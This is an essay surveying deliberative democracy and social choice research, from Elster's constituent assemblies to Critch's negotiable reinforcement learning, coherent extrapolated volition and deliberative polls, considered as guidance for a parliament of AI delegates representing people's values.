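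Agreement can also come from conformity. Elster would trust a democratic decision more if a minority had voted against it than if it were unanimous, because people may change even their real preferences when they see which way the majority is going. Each member of a unanimous group might have dissented if one other person had. He cites Solomon Asch's experiments on conformity and research on "group-think", in which members of a group reinforce one another's biases. A secret ballot does not prevent this, since it protects only people who still privately disagree.

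People also have limited time for discussion, and often the least when the issue matters most, so they cannot count on reaching unanimity even if unlimited time would allow it. Elster therefore argues that changing preferences through discussion can supplement aggregation but never replace it. Gutmann and Thompson accept that deliberation must end with a vote or some other rule, so the remaining dispute is mostly about what should come before the vote.

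### Philadelphia and Paris

Elster's study of constitution-making shows how argument and power mix in practice. His two main cases are the convention that drafted the American constitution in Philadelphia in 1787, which met in secret, and the French assembly that began work at Versailles in 1789 and debated in public.

Both assemblies heard threats. Delegates at Philadelphia spoke of foreign allies and the sword. In France, the king brought more troops to the area around Versailles in early July 1789, and Mirabeau, a leading deputy, told the assembly that the soldiers might forget they were soldiers by contract and remember that they were men by nature. He phrased this as a warning, but saying it in public may have helped to make it true, so Elster places it somewhere between a warning and a threat. The king claimed that the troops were there to control Paris and offered to move the assembly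 to another town. The deputies could not accept, because away from Paris they would lose the crowds that allowed them to threaten him. They asked him again to withdraw the troops and promised to take the good news to Paris, without needing to say what would happen if he refused. The Bastille fell the next day, and the king agreed to withdraw the troops.

Delegates in Philadelphia also argued from principle. Elbridge Gerry wanted to limit the number of new western states so that they could never outnumber the Atlantic ones. Roger Sherman appealed to interest, replying that the delegates' own grandchildren might live in the west. George Mason instead argued that the delegates should not sacrifice what they knew to be right because it might favour states that did not yet exist, and that new states must enter as equals. Pure bargaining could have done little for those states, which had no delegates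 to trade votes or make threats.

Speakers in such assemblies usually present their interests as principles. Large parties ask for majority voting, saying that the country needs stable government, and small parties ask for proportional elections, saying that democracy needs broad representation. At the Philadelphia convention, John Dickinson called it unfair to leave any state without a seat in the Senate, while James Madison called any departure from representation by population unjust. Elster argues that some people do care about the public interest, since otherwise nobody would gain by appealing to it. Some people also act against their own interest. After the fall of communism in Czechoslovakia, Václav Havel's movement could have swept the first elections under majority voting, but it chose a proportional system so that every political tendency, including the communists, would have seats.

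Damele, in *Argumentation, negotiation and persuasion in constitution-making processes*, quotes a claim from Elster's *Arguing and Bargaining in Two Constituent Assemblies* (2000) that even purely self-interested speakers may be "forced or induced" to use the language of impartial argument. Elster calls the benefit of this pretence "the civilizing force of hypocrisy". A speaker who must defend a proposal as good for everyone has to choose one that can plausibly be defended that way, and it may give the other side more than a private deal would have. The speaker can also be held to the same principle later. For example, a small party that secured proportional elections by appealing to fair representation will find it awkward to oppose them once it has grown.

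Hypocrisy should do the most good in front of an audience, but an audience can also make people reluctant to change their minds. Madison later explained that members of the Constitutional Convention who had taken a position in public would have felt bound to keep it for consistency, whereas in secret they remained open to argument. Elster accepts this, but adds that people who meet in secret have less need to present their proposals as serving the public, so they bargain more. Madison's notes record both exceptionally fine discussions and exceptionally hard bargaining.

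The French records contain neither. Every speaker appealed to the public interest, but many deputies spoke and voted against their convictions. The radicals insisted on roll-call votes, and lists of deputies who had opposed the radicals circulated in Paris. Elster attributes the defeat of a second chamber and an absolute veto for the king largely to the resulting fear.

The serious French bargaining took place in private, and it failed. In August 1789 three leading deputies offered a fourth, Jean-Joseph Mounier, the second chamber and the veto. In return, the king would give up his right to dissolve the assembly, the second chamber could only delay laws, and there would be regular conventions to revise the constitution. Mounier refused, and he later lost on both the chamber and the veto. By his own account he would not make concessions on a matter of principle, though later historians thought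 he expected to win without them.

Elster recommends secret committees followed by public debate in the full assembly. He thinks Philadelphia had too little publicity, the French assembly had too much, and the makers of the Spanish constitution of 1978 perhaps had nearly the right amount. The comparison is suggestive, but the two eighteenth-century assemblies differed in other ways. The French deputies worked near an angry crowd and a hostile army, and might have found open debate less frightening in a calmer place. Plenary speeches also do not fully explain the outcome. According to *Introducing Constituent Assemblies*, committees work out many of the crucial decisions in modern constitution-making.

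Mansbridge also cites Jürg Steiner and colleagues, who coded debates in four national legislatures and found that speakers showed more respect for others' claims when the debates were closed to the public. She suggests that bargaining itself may have produced some of that respect. It could equally be that speakers had no audience to impress. In a value parliament, the corresponding choice would be whether to let principals watch their delegates talk.

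### Can reasons explain what people do?

Eriksen objects that, for Elster, impartial reasons can justify a decision but not cause it. In *Explaining Social Behavior* (2007), Elster explains action by people's desires and beliefs, and treats action on moral norms as understandable but not rational. Eriksen finds it paradoxical that, on this view, only public reasons can justify an outcome but private desires always bring it about.

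His test case is the long resistance to universal suffrage. Defenders of literacy requirements said voters needed enough education to judge public affairs. Elster grants that this argument is impartial but says the real motive was prejudice or group interest. Eriksen replies that many people at the time sincerely believed the argument, and that education and property did then go together. Someone who speaks from prejudice also means what he says, so he cannot be using it as a strategy. Calling the belief a prejudice judges people by standards they did not have, so it cannot explain why they acted as they did.

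Eriksen is right that sincerity is possible, but a sincere belief can still serve an interest. Elster himself made this point in 1986. Social scientists disagree about how economies work, and people naturally believe the theory that favours their own group. He thought some supporters of the early Reagan administration had done this. The property owner who honestly thought the poor unfit to vote may also have come to believe it because it suited him. Delegates who speak sincerely can therefore still be presenting their principals' interests as arguments. Eriksen's criticism also applies better to the 2007 book than to the study of the assemblies, which describes Mason and Havel as moved by reasons.

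### Letting interests into the discussion

If interests will enter the discussion anyway, it may be better to state them openly. Mansbridge gives the example of a couple with job offers in different cities. If they can speak only of what is good for "us", they may never notice that one of them would give up far more than the other. Being able to say "I would lose by this" lets them work out what the winner owes the loser.

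Cohen and Joel Rogers accept statements like "this is good for my group" as information but not as justification, because they tell others something relevant without giving them a reason to agree. Mansbridge thinks this distinction fails, because if everyone affected says a policy is in their interest, the group needs no further reason to adopt it.

She also separates haggling, in which one side gains only what the other loses, from negotiation, in which the parties look for the interests behind their demands. Her example comes from the management theorist Mary Parker Follett. One person in a library wants the window open for cooler air and another wants it shut to avoid a draught, so they open a window in the next room. Such solutions require the parties to disclose their real interests and to trust each other not to exploit them. That is demanding because a party can gain by being dishonest,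 as B did by understating the value of the compromise in the three-option example.

Good discussion can also leave people further apart. Workers who believed that their interests matched their employer's may learn, by talking among themselves and then with the employer, that the facts are not as management described them. Mansbridge considers this a success because the workers now understand their interests better. When discussion clarifies a conflict without resolving it, she thinks the parties should negotiate, and vote if that fails. In her view, majority rule is fair only where people who lose on one issue can expect to win on others. A group that would lose every time needs a share of the outcomes proportional to its size.

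This leaves the question of which deals count as fair. Simone Chambers, a political theorist close to Habermas, proposes that citizens deliberate to decide when bargaining is appropriate. Mansbridge replies that they must then apply some standard of fairness that does not come from deliberation.

Habermas gave bargaining a larger place in *Between Facts and Norms* (1992) than in his early work, and he set out conditions for fair compromise. When discussion finds no interest that everyone shares, the parties may compromise, but only if the deal is better for all of them than no deal, excludes free riders, and requires nobody to contribute more than they get back. The parties may use pressure, but the procedure should give them equal opportunities to use it. Labour law does something similar when it protects the right to strike, because employers could otherwise dictate terms.

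Mansbridge and eight colleagues, including Chambers, took a stricter view in *The Place of Self-Interest and the Role of Power in Deliberative Democracy* (2010). They count some negotiation as deliberation, including the search for solutions like Follett's and the division of a fixed sum by parties who both want a fair split. They exclude coercive power, meaning force and the threat of sanctions. They therefore also exclude majority voting, which imposes a result on the losers, though they think democracies need it and can justify it.

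The budget example shows where these two standards differ. Equal threats leave the even split unchanged, but if the talks fail and both sides carry out their threats, both end up worse off than if neither had made any. An enforceable ban on threats avoids that loss.

Neither kind of rule removes every advantage. Suppose A threatens nobody but has other funds, so it would still score 0.4 without a deal, while B would get nothing. If B's share is x, A gains 0.6 − x from a deal and B gains x. The product of these gains is largest at x = 0.3, the same share B got when A made a threat. Mansbridge's condition is broader than a ban on threats. She holds that a bargain is fair to the degree that the parties start out free and equal and do not mean to deceive each other. She adds that no real society fully meets this condition, so decisions are only ever more or less legitimate. In her view, treating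 them as wholly illegitimate would mostly hurt the disadvantaged, who would usually do worse if the powerful ruled without even these imperfect procedures.

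## Which disagreements argument can settle

A vote or a deal can end any dispute, but whether argument can resolve it depends on why people disagree. Canteen diners may disagree about a fact, such as whether clams feel pain, or about a basic value, such as whether an animal's pain matters at all. They may also disagree because one of them has made a reasoning error and holds two conflicting views without noticing. Most real disputes mix these causes, and people who argue about meat or abortion often cannot say how much of their disagreement would remain if they agreed on the facts.

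### Betting on the facts

Delegates who disagree about a fact can make a deal without settling it. Suppose A thinks there is a 90 per cent chance of a dry summer and B thinks there is a 10 per cent chance. They could share control of a budget equally, or they could agree that A controls all of it if the summer is dry and B controls all of it if it isn't. Each expects 0.9 of the control from the bet, compared with 0.5 from sharing, so both prefer the bet, even though it will leave one of them with none.

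In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) applied bets between people with different beliefs to a machine that two parties build together. In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. If the robot gives Alice the whole cake when it sees red and Bob the whole cake when it sees green, each expects 27, compared with 20 from sharing the cake equally.

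A policy is Pareto optimal if nobody can improve it for one party without making it worse for the other. Critch proved that a machine with such a policy must use each party's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that party. It must also change the weight it gives each party as evidence comes in, multiplying the weight by the probability that the party had assigned to what the machine observed.

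If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red, their weights become 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 27 and sharing it scores 20, so the robot gives her all of it. A robot with fixed weights could not carry out the bet. It would share the cake if Alice's weight were between one third and two thirds, and outside that range it would give the whole cake to the same person whatever colour it saw. When the parties hold the same beliefs, their weights never change and the rule becomes an ordinary weighted sum.

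Under Critch's rule, a group that makes poor forecasts loses influence over every later question, even those unrelated to its forecasts, which is odd for a value parliament. If the robot saw a second red cake after the same predictions, Alice would count 81 times as much as Bob, although neither had changed their values. Critch suggests that to someone whose mind worked this way, with several outlooks that each combined beliefs and values, the shift might feel like finding the answer to a moral question.

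### Agreeing for opposite reasons

Everyone consents to the bet, but Mongin, in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015), denies that this kind of consent carries any weight. He imagines a poor country with old crafts and a peaceful way of life, where an international organisation offers to build a bridge to a fast-growing neighbour. Some people expect the bridge to bring in many foreign goods and techniques, and they welcome it because they want the old way of life to disappear. The rest want the old way of life to continue, and they expect the bridge only to make life a little more convenient. Everyone supports the bridge, but one group or the other will be badly disappointed.

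Mongin calls this spurious unanimity, because people agree on what to do while their reasons conflict. He argues that an outsider who wants to respect these people's judgement can draw only on their preferences and the reasons behind them. A bare preference is not a reason, so the case for the bridge has to come from their reasons, which conflict. Their agreement therefore gives the organisation no reason to build or to refuse. The obituary *Philippe Mongin* gives another example, in which two sides agree to go to war because both are confident.

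In the standard theory of rational choice, if two people assign different probabilities to events and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite orders, there are infinitely many gambles that both will accept for opposite reasons.

Critch could reply that consent has a practical use, because he wants two nations to find a shared machine attractive enough that they don't build rival ones. A government decides whether to sign an agreement based on what it expects to result, whatever an outsider thinks of its reasons. If the alternative is an arms race, a spurious agreement may well be worth having. But no single probability could justify the cake bet to both owners. The bet is better than sharing for Alice only if the chance of red is above two thirds, and for Bob only if it is below one third, so an arbitrator who knew nothing about the robot's sensors would still know that at least one of them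 was mistaken.

### Pooling what the delegates know

Argument could correct that mistake. If Alice and Bob explained their predictions to each other and settled on one probability, at least one of them would reject the bet, and the obvious deal would be to share the cake.

Sometimes pooling information produces an answer that nobody had before. In another of Mongin's examples, two people take turns drawing a ball from an urn in which one ball in ten is white and the rest are black. Each looks at the ball in private and puts it back. Suppose both draw white. An observer asks each of them whether the number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. Each thinks the other probably drew black, so each says odd and puts the chance of an even number at only 10 per cent. Any average of their beliefs would also be 10 per cent. But the observer can work out that only someone who had drawn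 white would say odd, so both balls were white and the number is even. When the two people hear each other's answers, they can work this out too, and both change their minds.

A natural repair to the idea that unanimity should count is to respect it only when people also agree on the probabilities. Mongin tests this repair with the urn and finds that it fails when people's shared belief comes from separate pieces of private information. Having people report their beliefs to each other once may not fix this, and he suspects that in harder cases they would have to keep reporting their revised beliefs without end. He links this to Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem, which says that two people must have equal beliefs if they start from the same probabilities and each knows what the other now believes, knows that the other knows this, and so on.

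Critch assumes that his two parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree, which can happen if they started from different assumptions. He admits that his assumption is unrealistic when one party has seen something that the other has not. The party without the information might then give up some of its weight in exchange for it.

Alice might also have a reason to keep information to herself. If she has secretly tested the robot's camera and knows the cake will look red, the bet will get her the whole cake, worth 30. If she tells Bob, he will insist on sharing, and she will get 20.

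Even delegates with a common goal may mislead each other if they differ over how much evidence is enough. Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2005), in *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules*, describe three jurors who all want to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Each has one private piece of evidence, which is informative but could be wrong. Two would convict only if all three pieces pointed to guilt, while the third would convict if even one did. The jurors report their evidence to one another before they vote, and conviction must be unanimous.

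Suppose the third juror's evidence points to innocence and the two cautious jurors report theirs truthfully. His report matters only if both of them have evidence of guilt, because otherwise they will acquit whatever he says. But if both do, he wants a conviction, and he can get one only by claiming that his evidence also points to guilt. If either of them doesn't, the lie does him no harm, since he can still vote to acquit. The cautious jurors can work this out too, so they have little reason to believe him, and the jury loses a third of its evidence.

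According to Austen-Smith and Feddersen, Coughlan (2000) found that if all members of a committee want the same thing, discussion can bring out everything they know under any voting rule. If their aims differ and everyone knows how they differ, no voting rule will make them all honest.

Austen-Smith and Feddersen found an exception for committees that decide by majority and whose members are unsure of one another's aims. In such a committee, the juror who lies about his evidence may persuade two cautious colleagues to convict, as he hopes. But he may instead persuade two colleagues like himself to convict when all three pieces of evidence pointed to innocence. By their formula, if each piece of evidence is right 80 per cent of the time, he does best to be honest as long as the chance that any given colleague is cautious is below about 64 per cent. Uncertainty doesn't help under a unanimity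 rule, because he can lie and still veto a conviction he doesn't want. Austen-Smith and Feddersen conclude that requiring people to declare their biases before a discussion discourages honest reporting. This counts against Mansbridge's advice to state interests openly, and it is a problem for a value parliament because principals would want to publish and check their delegates' aims.

The problem may depend on whether delegates can prove what they know. *Deliberation with Evidence* (Mathis, 2011) changed the model to let members show verifiable evidence, which reversed both conclusions. Unanimity became the only voting rule that always encourages full sharing, and uncertainty about other members' aims generally prevented full sharing. The result assumes that every member is equally well informed, which delegates seldom would be. Even so, a designer should probably care more about whether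 delegates must produce evidence than about how they vote. An AI delegate could hand over a laboratory report or rerun a calculation in front of the others, but it would find it much harder to prove how strongly its principal feels.

### Errors of reasoning

A diner believes that every animal's death matters equally, and he votes for the clam linguine to spare the pigs. He knows that a plate of linguine takes twenty clams and that one pig makes pies for two hundred people, but he has never applied his principle to these numbers. By that principle, a plate of linguine is four thousand times worse than a serving of pie.

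If a delegate votes for a dish he has no reason to want, pure bargaining would take his vote as it stands, and other delegates might even make concessions to get him to change it. An argument could show him the mistake in a minute. Moorhouse and MacAskill, in Forethought's essay on convergence, call such errors "transparent", meaning that the person who made one can see it as soon as someone points it out.

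The diner still has to decide what to do about the inconsistency. He could stop voting for the linguine or give up the idea that a clam's death matters as much as a pig's. Logic doesn't determine which of the two he should drop. Another diner with the same two views might choose differently, and a third might not mind being inconsistent. Correcting an error of reasoning can therefore uncover a difference in basic values that nobody had noticed.

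### Whether reflection would bring people together

If argument could also settle disagreements about basic values, delegates would need to bargain only until they reached agreement through discussion. Moorhouse and MacAskill think most people are unlikely to come to agree on what is best and act on it, even with superintelligent advisers.

They argue that today's agreement is weak evidence of deeper agreement. Nearly everyone values health, wealth and autonomy, but these are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters and someone who thinks that people should get what they want can agree to build the same hospital. But with far better technology, the first might favour a state of constant bliss in which people had hardly any desires left, which the second would see as a loss. Agreement can also come from pressure to conform. The Mormon church endorsed polygamy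 until the American government pressed it to stop. In 1890 the church's president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

Reflection might even drive people apart. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare it to two people walking from the same spot. After ten metres they will still be close together, whichever directions they chose, but after a hundred miles even a small difference in direction will leave them far apart. Humanity has done very little moral reflection so far, which may be the only reason people agree as much as they do.

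Their main argument covers two possibilities. If there are objective moral truths, the correct view would probably strike most people as strange. People might accept it without acting on it, or avoid learning about it in case it changed what they wanted. If there are no such truths, nothing would lead different people to the same conclusion. Even two people who became classical utilitarians, and so wanted as much happiness as possible, would have to agree on which experiences are the happiest, including kinds nobody has ever had. They might also reflect differently. One might trust her first intuitions while the other preferred a simple theory, and one might be willing to move much further from her starting views.

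This case sets a high bar, because Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether people would agree closely enough to create a nearly ideal future, whereas people in the canteen only have to agree on lunch. Two utilitarians who would fill a galaxy with different kinds of happiness may easily agree to stop buying pork from factory farms. The comparison with walking also works best if everyone walks alone, since people who talk on the way might stay closer together. Even so, argument would probably never bring all the members of a parliament to the same values.

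### Wanting what is best

How much argument can change what people pursue depends on what they are trying to achieve. Suppose Alice wants to help the poor and believes that this is the best thing she could do. If she learned that something else was better, she might still want to help the poor. Philosophers call this motivation *de re*, because she wants one particular thing and happens to think it best. Or she might switch to the better thing, because she wanted all along to do whatever is best. They call this motivation *de dicto*.

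If Alice wants whatever is best, she has good reason to want her delegate to listen to moral arguments. But if she simply wants to help the poor, she would want to hear which programmes work, and she has no reason to welcome an argument that she should care about something else.

Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that most people are more like the second Alice. Politicians, for example, usually choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice. Someone may buy their partner a birthday present even though they suspect that years of ethical reflection would convince them to spend the money on strangers. In a short summary of the essay, MacAskill adds that people may deliberately avoid reflection that threatens their identity, ideology or self-interest. These examples are plausible, but they are not measurements, and the proportions could vary a good deal between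 issues.

Argument about values is still useful, partly because many disputes that look moral are really about something else. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention two people who disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect it to have different consequences. Delegates can't tell beforehand how much of a dispute is like this, so they have to argue for a while to find out what they need to bargain over.

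People who haven't made up their minds also have a reason to want arguments. If a diner is torn about whether pigs matter, his delegate could split his support evenly between the two sides, but the deal would be based on a doubt he hopes to resolve. He would probably prefer to hear the best case for each side before the canteen signs a long contract with a butcher. Many more people will be undecided when the question is new. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention digital minds designed to enjoy being servants, which most people have never had to consider. On a question like that, a delegate that keeps its principal's values fixed may have very few views to represent.

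### Extrapolated volition

An AI could try to predict where people's reflection would lead instead of waiting for them to reflect. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) introduces this idea with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Handing him box A would do what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in this deeper sense his volition. He proposed that a powerful AI should estimate the volition of everyone alive and act where these estimates strongly agree.

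The AI would imagine people who knew more, as Fred would if he looked inside the boxes, and who thought faster, so someone who planned to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might find a simpler method. These two changes deal with errors of fact and reasoning. The AI would also imagine people as more like the people they wish they were. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred but also wishes to be free of hatred, the AI would not count the murder as part of his volition.

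Finally, the AI would imagine that people "had grown up farther together", which makes its prediction something like a very long imaginary deliberation among everyone. People grow up by dealing with one another, and Yudkowsky hoped the prediction would capture the social influences that make them kinder. He did not want it to describe the person someone would become by making every decision alone in a padded cell. The AI might leave out influences that people would judge not worth including, such as the most appealing trash-talk television.

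Yudkowsky did not assume that the deliberation would end in agreement. He used "spread" for the AI's inability to predict what someone would want, "muddle" for contradictions among a person's wishes, and "distance" for how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are today. The AI should do less as any of these increases. It would consider how strong and clear people's wishes are as well as how many people hold them, so a strong, clear wish held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent. It would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about, and it should stop if the predictions became too chaotic.

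Yudkowsky gave human helpers much less freedom. He thought the matter was settled if a friend had heard the argument and still disagreed, because people are bad at predicting others' volition and too fond of interfering. He thought an AI would need different precautions.

The result could depend on the order in which people hear arguments. Yudkowsky accepted that if different possible future versions of Fred each learned enough to design an AI, they would probably design different ones. Suppose a diner in the canteen has no settled view and first hears that every animal's death matters equally, which he accepts. When he learns how many clams go into a plate of linguine, he gives up clams before pork. If he instead first hears that only the capacity to suffer matters, he might decide that clams are too simple to count, and the argument about equal deaths would no longer move him. He hears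 the same arguments in both cases but reaches opposite conclusions about clams.

When many people grow up together, the result also depends on who talks to whom and who speaks first. An AI could try many different orders, but wherever the results differed widely, it would hold back under Yudkowsky's rules. This is cautious, but it could leave the AI with little to do if reflection would scatter people's views as far as Moorhouse and MacAskill think. Somebody would also have to decide what counts as growing up well, and a priest and a philosophy professor would pick different teachers for Fred.

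A value parliament could test whether a debate's conclusions depend on speaking order by running the debate several times with the speakers in different orders. It could then keep the conclusions reached in most runs and leave delegates to bargain over the rest.

### Recording which value people judge wiser

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, object that extrapolation treats people as black boxes whose wishes an AI has to guess. They prefer to ask people and record the answers in a moral graph that anyone can inspect. Each point in the graph is a value, and each arrow leads from one value to another that people judge wiser in a particular kind of situation.

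To build the moral graph, a chatbot asks each participant how a system like ChatGPT should answer a hard question, such as one from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. If the participant replies with a slogan, the chatbot asks about real choices they have made and what they paid attention to when making them. It then writes the answers on a "values card". For example, someone who starts with "pro-choice" may end up with a card about encouraging the girl to make her own decision without pushing an agenda on her. A later research agenda, *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), praises this step for getting past ideological slogans to the criteria that guide people's decisions.

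Next, a language model writes a story about a person who used to act on one card and now acts on another. Participants read it and say whether the person became wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues define a wiser value as one that makes the old value unnecessary, either by clarifying what was important in the old one or by balancing it with something else that matters. If a majority thinks the person became wiser, the graph gains an arrow.

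The researchers then rank the values with PageRank, a method for ranking web pages by the links between them. PageRank passes support along the arrows, so if some people judge A wiser than B and others judge D wiser than A, both judgements help D. In an ordinary vote, a preference for A over B would not help D.

A trial on three divisive questions, with 500 Americans chosen to match the population by age, sex and political affiliation, produced a graph with 85 values and 100 arrows. About 89 per cent of participants felt that the process represented them well, and a similar share thought that their own value had been placed fairly. Among participants who had had or considered an abortion, the value named most often was informed autonomy. It rose in the PageRank ranking as more judgements came in, but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes. Klingefjord and colleagues read this as a sign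 that the graph can bring out expertise without anyone choosing the experts in advance. This is only one value on one question, but neither a vote nor a Nash product is designed to find expertise.

Participants judged a change in a fictional character, so the graph does not show that anyone changed their own mind. It also cannot settle every conflict, because the arrows sometimes form a loop, in which people judge each value wiser than the one before it and the first wiser than the last. The trial produced one small loop, which the researchers ignored when they ranked the values. They expect more loops on questions that are really about who wins and who loses, and suggest voting or separate AI models for those. They also don't know whether people in Nigeria, China or the United Arab Emirates would agree as readily as their American participants did.

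The stories are a more serious weakness. GPT-4 wrote them to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so an arrow may partly reflect how well GPT-4 told the story. Klingefjord and colleagues accept they don't yet know how much a convincing story can sway people. They suggest replacing the invented stories with real accounts, from users' conversations, of how people moved from one value to another.

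## What discussion does to groups of people

Majority votes can form a loop, as a few of the judgements in the moral graph did and as the votes in Newberry and Ord's parliament could. Some theorists think discussion prevents this even when people stay as divided over the answer as before, and researchers have tested this claim.

### Agreeing on what the question is

Suppose 99 people must choose whether their town gets its electricity from coal, natural gas or wind, and they fall into three equal groups.

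| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | coal | gas | wind |
| 33 | gas | wind | coal |
| 33 | wind | coal | gas |

Coal beats gas, gas beats wind, and wind beats coal, each by 66 to 33. A chair who holds a vote between two options and then puts the winner against the third can get any result she likes by choosing the first pair. The town ends up with wind if she starts with coal against gas, and with coal if she starts with gas against wind.

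This is a Condorcet cycle, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who described it. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no voting rule meeting a few modest conditions can avoid such problems for every possible set of rankings. William Riker argued in 1982 that election results therefore have little meaning as expressions of what the people want.

Now suppose the 99 people talk. They learn that coal is the cheapest and dirtiest option, wind is the most expensive and cleanest, and gas is in between. They come to see the choice as a trade-off between cost and clean air. The 33 people who want wind would then rank gas second, since gas is closer than coal to what they want. If no other rankings change, gas beats both coal and wind by 66 to 33. The cycle is gone, although each option is still the first choice of 33 people.

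The new rankings are single-peaked, meaning that the options can be ordered along a line so that each person has a favourite and likes the others less the further they lie from it on either side. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority votes on single-peaked rankings never cycle, and that the middle voter's favourite wins. A voter also cannot gain by lying. For example, a coal supporter who pretends to want wind can only move the middle away from coal.

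The cycle breaks even if only 17 of the 33 wind supporters move gas above coal, because gas then beats coal by 50 to 49.

In *Social choice theory and deliberative democracy* (2003), Dryzek and List used this idea to reconcile two schools that most people thought incompatible. Voting theorists had shown how often collective choices could be incoherent, while deliberation theorists expected reasoned ones. Dryzek and List argued that deliberation can create the conditions in which voting makes sense. People who defend their preferences in public must give reasons that others can follow, so they tend to settle on common terms. They then place the options in the same order on those terms, and each person ranks the options by their distance from a favourite. List notes that unanimity would also remove cycles but isn't necessary. He calls agreement about the terms of a question meta-agreement,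 and agreement about the answer substantive agreement.

### The test in deliberative polls

The political scientist James Fishkin designed the deliberative poll to find out what the public would think if it had a better chance to consider a question. Organisers interview a random sample of people and send them briefing materials with arguments for and against each option. The participants then spend a weekend in randomly assigned small groups and put questions to panels of experts who disagree with one another. Trained moderators stop anyone from dominating and do not steer the group towards or away from agreement. At the end, participants answer the original questions again.

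List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, analysed participants' rankings of options on thirteen issues from nine of these polls. For each issue, they calculated the largest share of participants whose rankings fitted a single line. In the electricity example, that share is two thirds before discussion and 100 per cent after. In the polls, it rose by ten percentage points on average, but the rise depended on how much public attention the issue had already received.

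| Earlier public attention | Issues | Average share before | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | 7 | 49% | +14 points |
| moderate | 3 | 31% | +12 points |
| high | 3 | 75% | −1 point |

The high-attention issues were Australia's head of state, the British monarchy and the airport in New Haven, Connecticut. Each had only three options, which makes a high share easier to reach, but the pattern remained when List and colleagues adjusted for this. The largest rise, from 52 to 80 per cent, came when people from the New Haven area discussed whether their towns should share tax revenue, a question few of them had thought about.

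By the measure List and colleagues used, agreement on the answer fell slightly on average, though it rose on four issues. In a poll for the Texas utility SWEPCO, 103 of the 149 people who had a first choice before the weekend of discussion wanted new wind or solar plants. Afterwards, 115 of 224 wanted energy conservation and 65 wanted wind or solar. First choices had become more spread out, but the share of rankings that fitted a single ordering of the options along a line had risen from 41 to 56 per cent.

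People could also produce single-peaked rankings by copying the positions of politicians they like, without thinking about the issue. List and colleagues found signs that learning played a part too. Participants' scores on factual questions rose by about 22 points out of 100. The share of single-peaked rankings rose by 15 points among participants who knew most at the end and by 5 points among the rest. On the three high-attention issues, the better informed moved closer to a common line, while the less informed moved further from it.

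The best evidence that discussion itself mattered comes from New Haven, where half the participants discussed the airport first and the other half discussed tax sharing first. In each group, most or all of the change on tax sharing came while that group was discussing it.

These results are less useful to a value parliament than they look. On all thirteen issues, one option already beat or tied every other before the weekend began, so the polls made cycles less likely but did not resolve a cycle among any group's top options. The effect was also missing on issues that people had already argued about at length, such as the British monarchy, and disputes over meat or abortion are more like that issue than like municipal tax sharing.

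### The price of a common line

Ottonelli and Porello (2012), in *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*, accept that single-peaked rankings prevent cycles, but they doubt that meta-agreement is a modest requirement. If everyone agrees that only productivity matters, and agrees on which options are more productive, they will all rank the options the same way. To disagree along a single line, people need two opposed values, such as productivity and fairness. They must also accept that whatever is better on one is worse on the other, and agree on what each option would do. Ottonelli and Porello conclude that this may be harder to achieve than agreement on the answer.

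The line describes the town's choice only if every cleaner source of electricity is also more expensive. If wind became cheaper than gas, the two values would no longer be opposites.

The 33 people who changed their rankings may have dropped a concern that the others didn't share. Suppose the town has a coal mine and a windy hill, its gas comes from abroad, and these people care most about local jobs. Ranking wind first, coal second and gas last then makes sense, though it looks confused if the issue is cost against clean air. In that case, the discussion got rid of the cycle by getting them to drop their concern for local jobs. Under the theory, anyone who accepts the common terms but keeps the old ranking is irrational. A value parliament could lose a minority's values this way without anyone noticing, because the votes would look more orderly than before.

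### When talk creates a cycle

Rad and Roy (2021), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, simulated discussion on a computer and found that it can create cycles when people are strongly biased towards their own opinions. In their model, each person has a ranking of three options and the members of a group announce their rankings in turn. After each announcement, every listener adopts whichever ranking r gives the lowest value of

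b × (distance from own ranking to r)² + (1 − b) × (distance from speaker's ranking to r)²

Here b is the listener's bias. Rad and Roy tried three measures of distance between rankings. The simplest to work with is the number of pairs of options that two rankings put in opposite orders.

A listener with a bias of 0.8 ranks wind, gas, coal and hears a speaker who ranks coal, gas, wind, so they disagree about all three pairs. Keeping the same ranking scores 0.2 × 9 = 1.8, while reversing one pair scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6, which is lower, so the listener reverses one pair. If they had disagreed about only two pairs, keeping the same ranking would score 0.8 and reversing one pair would score 1, so the listener would not change. With three options, a listener with this bias therefore changes their ranking only when the speaker's is its exact reverse.

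Suppose people change their rankings only when they hear from someone with the exact opposite ranking, and then reverse one adjacent pair. In a group of nine, two people rank coal > gas > wind, two rank gas > wind > coal, two rank wind > coal > gas, and three rank wind > gas > coal. Wind wins, beating gas by 5 to 4 and coal by 7 to 2. If one of the people who put coal first speaks, the last three each switch to either gas > wind > coal or wind > coal > gas. Unless all three make the same switch, the result is a cycle in which majorities prefer coal to gas, gas to wind, and wind to coal. Further discussion won't change anyone's ranking, because no two people in the group now have exactly opposite rankings.

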